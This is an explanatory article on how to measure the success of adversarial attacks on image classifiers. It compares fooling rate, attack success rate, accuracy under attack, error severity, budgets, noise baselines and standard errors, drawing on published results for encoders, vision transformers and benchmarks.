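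In the first row, the attack changes almost a third of the labels but lowers accuracy by only 2.46 points. Since 2c + e is 29.06% of the images, c + e, the share whose labels were wrong before the attack and then changed, must be at least half of that, or 14.53%. Between 46% and 92% of the changed labels were therefore already wrong. The attack success rate on initially correct images could be anything from 10% to 69%, because a classifier this poor starts with many wrong labels that the attack could happen to correct.

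The undefended DINO classifier, by contrast, has a clean error rate of only 15%, so most of the labels changed by the attack were correct beforehand. Its attack success rate must lie between 58.3% and 66.4%, close to the fooling rate of 63.35%.

Wrong labels changed more often than right ones in the complete version of ZePAD. The gap of 5.04 points means that at least 2.52% of the images were initially misclassified and changed label. Only 8.34% were initially misclassified, so at least 30% of the wrong labels changed. That minimum applies if every wrong label that changed became correct, in which case 16.95% + 2.52% = 19.47% of the images went from right to wrong, or 21% of those initially right. If fewer became correct, the share of wrong labels that changed would be higher and the share of right labels that changed would be lower. By the same calculation, wrong labels also changed more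 often for ZePAD without the third encoder (at least 24% against at most 19%) and for Gen-AF with its chosen learning rates (at least 24% against at most 9%). The calculation is inconclusive for the undefended classifier because the ranges overlap.

The better choice between the last two rows depends on the measure. Leaving out the third encoder improves the fooling rate from 21.99% to 19.36% and the drop in accuracy from 16.95 to 12.04 points, but it reduces accuracy under attack from 74.71% to 72.47%. The complete version loses more correct answers under attack because its clean accuracy is about seven points higher, and it still gets more answers right after the attack.

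Accuracy can rise under attack if the perturbation recovers more correct predictions than it loses. After Gen-AF training, the classifier built on the BYOL encoder pre-trained on CIFAR10 has an accuracy of 60.62% on clean STL10 images and 60.67% under one universal perturbation. STL10 has 8,000 test images, so this is a net gain of about four correct predictions. The perturbation may have changed many more predictions, some from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. In another comparison in the same paper, a classifier trained with the older defence TRADES has a clean accuracy of 50.50% and scores between 52.28% and 52.60% under five different attacks. It seems unlikely that all five attacks would raise accuracy by about two points, so a different training run or an error in the clean accuracy is at least as plausible an explanation.

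Comparing accuracy figures from different encoders can affect the case for a new defence. Lei and colleagues criticise Gen-AF for reducing clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%, but in Gen-AF's own tables these figures belong to different encoders. The first is for a SimCLR encoder pre-trained on CIFAR10, before the defence, and the second is for one pre-trained on ImageNet, after it. For the same encoder, clean accuracy on this task rose from 62.81% to 68.69% with ImageNet pre-training and barely changed with CIFAR10 pre-training (81.99% to 82.14%). Gen-AF does reduce clean accuracy on some other tasks, so the general complaint has some basis, but this example doesn't support it.

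### A targeted attack without known labels

In May 2026, Lei and colleagues published the targeted attack mentioned earlier, which moves each image's features towards those of a "threat image" the attacker has chosen. A trained network computes a separate perturbation for each image.

The paper reports "adversarial test accuracy", which is the accuracy under attack, and the "targeted fooling rate", which is the share of all altered images that the classifier gives the same label as the threat image, even if that label is wrong. For example, if the classifier mistakes a threat image of a sheep for a dog, the attack succeeds on every altered image that the classifier labels "dog".

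The researchers tested ten encoders pre-trained on CIFAR10. They trained the attack on CIFAR10, STL10 or ANIMALS10 and tested it on all three. When the attack was both trained and tested on CIFAR10, the targeted fooling rate was at least 99.98% and accuracy under attack was 10.21% for every encoder. If a classifier gives every image the same label and the ten classes are equally common, accuracy should be 10%. The paper doesn't explain the extra 0.21 points, but averaging accuracy over batches of unequal size could account for them. On STL10, accuracy was 9.99% wherever the targeted rate reached 100%. On ANIMALS10, whose classes are not equally common, accuracy at a targeted rate of 100% was 6.48%, presumably because the target class makes up that share of the test images.

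On CIFAR10, a complete collapse like this would have an ordinary fooling rate of about 90%. Going by the clean accuracies in the 2024 paper, accuracy would drop by 80 to 85 points. The same attack would score 100% on a third measure because it worked on every image.

When the attack only partly succeeds, the targeted rate can bear no relation to the accuracy. The following results are for ANIMALS10, with the attack trained on CIFAR10.

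| Encoder | Accuracy under attack | Targeted fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| SupCon | 7.58% | 98.25% |
| MoCo v2+ | 14.42% | 26.72% |
| NNCLR | 28.49% | 39.98% |
| BYOL | 36.74% | 33.65% |
| MoCo v3 | 55.39% | 21.20% |

MoCo v2+ and MoCo v3 have similar targeted rates, but under attack the MoCo v3 classifier still labels more than half of the images correctly, while the MoCo v2+ classifier labels only one in seven correctly. For MoCo v2+, correct labels and target labels add up to 41.14%, so at least 58.86% of the images received some other label. The attack moved its features far enough to make most of the classifications wrong, but usually not to the attacker's target.

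The targeted rate also doesn't start from zero. With ten equally common classes, about 10% of images have the target label without any attack. When the researchers replaced their measure of feature distance with InfoNCE, the targeted rate on CIFAR10 and STL10 was between 9.5% and 12.0% for all six encoders. This is about the rate expected without an attack, though they describe it as a low success rate.

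With a third measure, cosine distance, the targeted rate was 0% in several cases, including MoCo v2+ on CIFAR10. This means the perturbation changed the label of every image that the classifier had previously given the target label, probably about a tenth of the test set. The attack may have made the classifier give every image the same label, other than the target, but the targeted rate alone can't show whether this happened.

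### CLIP and other vision transformers

ResNet18 is small by current standards, but Lei and colleagues also attacked a vision transformer version (ViT-B/32) of CLIP, an encoder trained on pairs of images and captions. When the attack was trained and tested on CIFAR10, the targeted rate was 99.98% and accuracy was again about 10% (10.21%). When the attack trained on CIFAR10 was tested on ANIMALS10, the targeted rate was 67.67% and the classifier still labelled 32.54% of the images correctly.

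These last two percentages add up to slightly more than 100%, which is possible because an image of the target class counts towards both when the classifier labels it correctly. The attack therefore affected CLIP's features differently from those of MoCo v2+, since nearly every image either received the target label or kept or regained its correct one. The paper doesn't give CLIP's clean accuracy or the share of labels that changed, so readers can't work out the accuracy drop or the ordinary fooling rate.

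In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) study CLIP and vision transformers with another attack that does not use labels. Their perturbation moves the feature vector and disturbs the network's attention, which determines how much weight it gives to each part of the image. They tested the attack on three vision transformers using ImageNetV2, a newer test set for the ImageNet classes, with a small perturbation budget of 2/255. The table for this experiment lists only attack success rates.

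| Attack | Uses labels | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | yes | 99.9% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Features only | no | 97.9% | 96.5% | 98.1% |
| Attention only | no | 86.4% | 85.5% | 83.5% |
| Features and attention | no | 98.4% | 97.4% | 98.3% |

Attacking the features alone does nearly as well as an attack that uses the true labels, but how close the two are depends on what the rate measures. A fooling rate of 100% for the fast gradient sign method would require the predicted label to change even on every image the network had already misclassified, and an attack that uses true labels has no particular reason to cause that. The figure is easier to explain as error under attack, or as a success rate on initially correct images. If it is error under attack, the initially misclassified images raise the rate of every attack in the table, and they raise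 that of the weaker attention-only attack most. For example, if clean accuracy were 70% and no misclassified image became correct, the attention-only attack's 86.4% on ViT-B/16 would mean that it caused the network to misclassify another 56.4% of all images, or 80.6% of those the network had classified correctly.

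## Which numbers should an evaluation report?

Each of the common measures suits one purpose and can mislead when used for another. People choosing a classifier need to know how often it will be right, while those comparing two attacks want to exclude the mistakes the classifier made before either attack. People without labelled images can't measure accuracy at all, so they need a measure that doesn't depend on labels.

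### The fooling rate

The fooling rate needs no true labels, so it works on unlabelled photographs, and mistakes in a test set's labels don't affect it.

Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, extend the measure to tasks other than classification. One is semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a category to every pixel. Counting the images whose output changes would be useless here, since almost any perturbation changes a few pixels. They start instead from whatever score M researchers already use to compare a network's output with the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to R. They then replace the correct answer with the network's own output for the clean image. The generalized fooling rate is

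GFR(M) = [R − M(ŷ_δ, ŷ)] / R

where ŷ is the output for the clean image and ŷ_δ the output for the altered one. If M is ordinary accuracy and R is 1, then M(ŷ_δ, ŷ) is the share of labels that stay the same, and the formula gives the usual fooling rate. In the example of 1,000 images, 370 labels stay the same, so the rate is 1 − 0.37, or 63%.

One argument is that a fooling rate should measure how much the perturbation changes the output, whatever the quality of the network. A poor network that resists attacks then gets credit for its resistance. Another is that some tasks have several scores, and a separate fooling rate for each would show when a perturbation damages one but not the others.

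Their segmentation results show that such a rate can differ greatly from the loss of quality. They measured quality by mean intersection over union, which divides the area where the prediction and the correct answer overlap by the total area they cover, then averages this ratio over the categories. Random noise barely lowered the score of a network called FCN-Alex, from 46.2% to 45.7%, yet the generalized fooling rate was 14.3%. Their strongest perturbation lowered the score to 8.0% and had a rate of 89.6%, so both measures indicate severe damage for a strong attack.

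A useless classifier can score perfectly on measures that reward resistance to attack regardless of accuracy. For example, a classifier that answers "fox" for every image has a fooling rate of 0% under any attack. Its attack success rate and accuracy drop are also zero, because it still classifies every fox image correctly. With ten equally common classes, its accuracy is 10% before and after the attack, and only these two accuracies show that it is useless.

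The fooling rate also counts changes that may do no harm, such as those from a wrong label to the correct one or from one wrong label to another. If a user only needs to know whether a picture shows a dog, changing a dog's label from "wolf" to "fox" makes no difference.

### Accuracy under attack and attack success rate

Accuracy under attack is the share of right answers that a user gets if an attacker alters every image. If the attacker alters only a share p of them, chosen at random, the expected accuracy is

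(1 − p) × clean accuracy + p × accuracy under attack

so a user needs both accuracies and some idea of p. Carlini and colleagues recommend always reporting clean accuracy for a similar reason. Where attacks are rare and their consequences mild, even a small loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable.

The size of that loss is often unclear, because papers on robust classifiers seldom give the accuracy of a comparable ordinary network. *VanillaBench* supplies this figure for the models on RobustBench. In the CIFAR-10 ranking with a budget of 8/255, the robust models average 87.5% accuracy on clean images and 53.4% under attack. Ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture are about 7.6 points more accurate on clean images. By the formula above, even an ordinary network that got every attacked image wrong would give more right answers overall than the average robust model, as long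 as attackers altered fewer than about 12% of the images. The robust model could still be the better choice if errors on attacked images do more harm than errors on clean ones.

Accuracy under attack reflects both the attack's effect and the classifier's ordinary errors. The attack success rate avoids this problem because it is computed only on images that the classifier labeled correctly before the attack.

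This restriction can reverse a comparison. Consider two invented models, neither of which has any recoveries under attack.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| Attack success rate | 50% | 30% |
| Accuracy under attack | 45% | 42% |
| Accuracy drop | 45 points | 18 points |

Model 2 has the lower attack success rate and the smaller accuracy drop, but Model 1 classifies more images correctly both with and without the attack. If all errors are equally harmful, Model 1 is the better choice regardless of how many images are attacked.

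The two success rates also cover different sets of images. With 1,000 test images, Model 1's rate covers the 900 it classifies correctly, and Model 2's covers 600. Suppose Model 1 also classifies all of those 600 correctly. The attack succeeds on 450 of Model 1's 900 images, and up to 300 of these could be images that Model 2 gets wrong even without an attack. In that case, the attack on Model 1 succeeds on only 150 of the 600 shared images, or 25%, which is less than Model 2's 30%. If all 450 are shared images, the rate is 75%. Researchers can compare the models on the same images by also reporting both success rates on the shared images, although these are probably easier than average.

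Accuracy under attack and attack success rate can rank two classifiers in opposite orders. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists the accuracy of robust ImageNet classifiers on the same 1,000 images before and after AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255. XCiT-S12 falls from 74.5% to 43.1%, and WRN-50-2 falls from 69.6% to 42.4%. XCiT-S12 is more accurate both before and after the attack, but the attack turns about 42% of its correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 39% for WRN-50-2.

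The same happens with video classifiers in *VCR-Bench*, a benchmark by Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues (2026). Averaged over attacks, the success rate is 68.9% against UniFormerV2 and 59.6% against TPN. UniFormerV2 is still more accurate under attack (27.0% versus 25.5%) because its clean accuracy is 86.7%, compared with 63.1% for TPN.

### Errors of different severity

None of these measures shows how serious an error is. In 2020, Mopuri and colleagues proposed counting only changes between labels that differ enough in meaning. They measure this difference with Wu–Palmer similarity, a standard score based on WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree of categories. The score is twice the depth of the closest category that contains both labels, divided by the sum of the labels' own depths. Two labels at depth 10 score 16/20, or 0.8, if their closest shared category is at depth 8,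 and 0.3 if it is at depth 3.

With a threshold of 0.7, only the second of these changes would count as fooling. About 95% of pairs of ImageNet labels score below 0.7, so the measure leaves out only changes between closely related labels.

By this measure, universal perturbations consistently did more damage than attacks computed for each image separately. DeepFool and a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack did the least. Dominant labels help to explain the difference. On GoogLeNet, one universal perturbation gave all 50,000 validation images labels from only 17% of the classes, so many images got labels unrelated to their content. DeepFool looks for the nearest boundary, which usually separates similar classes, so its wrong labels are usually closer to the correct ones.

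Distance in WordNet is only a rough guide to harm. Brain coral and jackfruit score 0.46, so confusing them counts as a serious error, although the two look alike and the mistake could be harmless. A simpler option is to sort the labels into groups and count only the attacks that move an image's label from one group to another. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro, 2020) divides the 1,000 ImageNet labels into 11 groups, such as dogs, birds and vehicles, and designs an attack that tries to make this kind of change. The count is easy to explain, but it treats all changes between groups as equally serious. For a particular use, the groups should reflect which mistakes are harmful, so an evaluation of a traffic-sign system might put "stop" in a group of its own.

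### Budgets, combined attacks and baselines

A success rate also depends on the perturbation budget, which limits how much the attacker may change an image. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy and success rate against this budget, partly to catch faulty attacks. The success rate should never fall as the budget grows, and it should eventually reach 100%. An attacker who may change each pixel value by half the full range can turn any picture uniformly grey, and no classifier can then do better than guessing. A curve that levels off below 100% points to a problem with the attack. For attacks without a budget, they recommend reporting the perturbation size instead, since the success rate should always be 100%.

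The curve also matters for comparing defences, because their ranking can change with the budget. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ranked 20 CIFAR-10 and 10 ImageNet models at a range of budgets. When they measured perturbations by Euclidean length, 17 of the CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places. When they limited the change to each pixel value instead, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places. At the usual budget of 4/255, one ImageNet model kept 53.9% accuracy under AutoAttack and another kept 45.2%, but the second was more accurate at larger budgets.

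Scionis and colleagues suggest ranking models by the area under the whole curve, as a share of the best area their collection of models could jointly achieve. The two ImageNet models then score 75.0% and 74.1%. This avoids choosing a budget but, as they acknowledge, hides where each model is strong. The curve also starts at clean accuracy, so ordinary errors still affect the score.

Carlini and colleagues recommend combining the results of several attacks image by image. Suppose one attack succeeds on 420 of the 700 correctly classified images in the example, and a second succeeds on 350, including 70 on which the first failed. The best single attack has a success rate of 60%, but an attacker who can use both succeeds on 490 images, or 70%. Reporting the attacks only separately would therefore overstate the classifier's robustness.

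Even a standard combination of attacks can miss many adversarial perturbations. For one ImageNet model and a Euclidean perturbation budget of 3, AutoAttack left 20.3% of the images correctly classified, while the larger set of attacks that Scionis and colleagues assembled left 15.5%. Nearly a quarter of the apparent robustness was therefore due to AutoAttack failing to find perturbations that existed.

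Random noise can serve as a check in two ways. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random perturbations per image. If any of them succeeds where the real attack failed, the attack needs improving. Others, such as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, use noise of the same size as the perturbation as a baseline. In Mopuri and colleagues' 2018 paper, noise of up to 10 grey levels changed 8.4% to 12.9% of predicted labels on six ImageNet networks. One of their data-free perturbations changed 91.8% of the labels on VGG-F and 37.3% on ResNet-152. Noise changed about a seventh as many labels as the perturbation on VGG-F and about a quarter as many on ResNet-152.

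In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) test models that classify records of network traffic as harmless or malicious. They subtract the rate at which noise fools a model from the attack's success rate. For the model TabICL on one dataset, the difference was 35.1 points at the smallest budget and 0.6 points at the largest, where noise fooled the model almost as often as the attack did. On a second dataset, the difference rose from 0.1 to 51.4 points over the same budgets. Evaluations should report the two rates themselves, because a small difference could mean that both are low or that both are high.

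The same researchers also submitted unchanged records twice, and every model gave the same answer both times. This test takes little effort and rules out randomness in the classifier as a cause of label changes.

Targeted success rates need a baseline, because a classifier can return the target label through ordinary error. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, measured this baseline for backdoor attacks, in which the attacker tampers with the training data so that a pattern added to an image later makes the classifier return a chosen label. A classifier trained on clean labels still gave the label "deer" to 0.1% of trucks with the pattern, and "cat" to 6.1% of dogs with it. If a targeted success rate were 10%, almost all of it would be due to the attack for trucks, but more than half would be ordinary error for dogs.

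### What current benchmarks report

Like RobustBench, most recent benchmarks and toolkits use the true label as their reference. Plinskiy and colleagues report clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and the success rate among initially correct videos, and their software records the budget, the random seed and the videos used. They describe the attacks as targeted, but in their results accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy times (1 − success rate), so any wrong label must have counted as a success, not just the target.

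HEART's *Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation of a software toolkit, distinguishes "robust" accuracy, measured on all images, from "adversarial" accuracy, measured only on those classified correctly before the attack. It recommends subtracting either from clean accuracy to judge robustness. In the example, subtracting robust accuracy gives the familiar drop of 39 points. If adversarial accuracy is calculated as a share of the 700 initially correct images, it is 40% and the difference is 30 points. But an attack that does nothing would leave adversarial accuracy at 100%, and the difference would be −30 points. The subtraction only makes sense if both accuracies are calculated as shares of all 1,000 images.

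*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, which compares attacks instead of classifiers. Many evaluations use mismatched models, unverified code or unequal computing budgets, so AttackBench ranks implementations of attacks under the same conditions. The ranking helps researchers choose a strong implementation before they measure anything else.

None of these sources uses the fooling rate as a standard measure. Anyone who wants to relate a published fooling rate to their results needs the individual predictions.

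### Sampling error

A different set of test images would give slightly different percentages. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a fooling rate F measured on N images, it is √(F(1 − F)/N), which is 1.5 percentage points for a rate of 63% on 1,000 images.

The accuracy drop needs another formula, because both accuracies come from the same images. Give each image a score of 1 if it goes from right to wrong, −1 if it goes from wrong to right, and 0 otherwise. The drop is the average score, (b − c)/N. The average squared score is (b + c)/N, so the variance of the scores is (b + c)/N − ((b − c)/N)². Dividing the variance by N and taking the square root gives

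standard error of the drop = √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N

In the example, b + c is 450 and (b − c)²/N is 152.1. The square root of the difference is about 17.3, and dividing by N gives a standard error of 1.7 points. The range within two standard errors of the measured drop is about 36 to 42 points. The attack success rate has a slightly larger standard error, 1.9 points, because it is computed on only 700 images.

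A reader who knows only the two accuracies can't apply this formula. Treating the accuracies as coming from separate sets of images gives 2.1 points, which is too high here. With the same two accuracies, the true value could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.9 points, depending on the number of recoveries.

The formula also works for two classifiers tested on the same images, if b is the number of images that only the first gets right and c is the number that only the second gets right. In the results that Reznik and colleagues list, XCiT-S12 leads WRN-50-2 under attack by seven images out of 1,000. That lead exceeds two standard errors only if the number of images that just one of the models got right is at most 12. Two different architectures probably disagree far more often, so the order of these two models under attack is uncertain. The video benchmark used only 100 videos, so an accuracy of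 26% in a single run would have a standard error of 4.4 points, much more than the 1.5 points between UniFormerV2 and TPN.

These formulas account only for the choice of test images. They leave out the variation that comes from retraining the classifier or computing a new perturbation. In one experiment by Nassiri and colleagues, an attacker mislabelled some of the example records that TabICL uses to make predictions. The model's accuracy averaged 88.2% over five trials, each with 1,000 test records. The standard deviation between trials was 7.3 points, whereas the choice of test records alone would produce a standard error of about 1 point. The difference presumably arose because each trial also used different example records. Repeating the whole experiment is the only way to measure this kind of variation.

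### A minimal report

A short table lets readers calculate every rate discussed so far except the targeted and severity measures. The one below uses the example of 1,000 images, with an invented attack and budget.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Images attacked | all 1,000 test images, including 300 misclassified before the attack |
| Outcome counts | a = 280, b = 420, c = 30, d = 90, e = 180 |
| Attack | one universal perturbation, computed on the tested network with other images |
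| Budget | at most 10/255 per pixel value |
| Definition of success | an initially correct image becomes wrong |

A paper can report percentages instead of the five counts, since the counts can be calculated from the number of images, clean accuracy, accuracy under attack, attack success rate and fooling rate. With 1,000 images and rates of 70%, 31%, 60% and 63%, in that order, b is 60% of 700, or 420, so a = 700 − 420 = 280. Accuracy under attack gives c = 310 − 280 = 30, the fooling rate gives e = 630 − 420 − 30 = 180, and the remaining 90 images are d.

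Readers need the entry for the images attacked to interpret zeros. AutoAttack skips misclassified images, so c and e are always zero. The same zeros would mean something different if the attack had altered every image. When researchers combine several attacks, they also need to state which altered version of each image they counted, since one attack may correct a mistake that another leaves in place.

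Some evaluations need extra counts. For a targeted attack, the report needs the number of images the classifier assigns to the target class before and after the attack, ideally excluding images that truly belong to that class. If the classifier can refuse to answer, refusals need their own category because they are neither right answers nor wrong labels. A noise baseline needs a second set of the five counts, for random perturbations with the same budget.

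Measuring the severity of errors requires a file with the true label, the clean prediction and the attacked prediction for every image, because counts alone don't show it. Plinskiy and colleagues' software already saves both predictions for each video. Other researchers can use such a file to apply their own definition of a serious error, compare two classifiers on the images that both got right, and recalculate every rate if someone later corrects the test set's labels.
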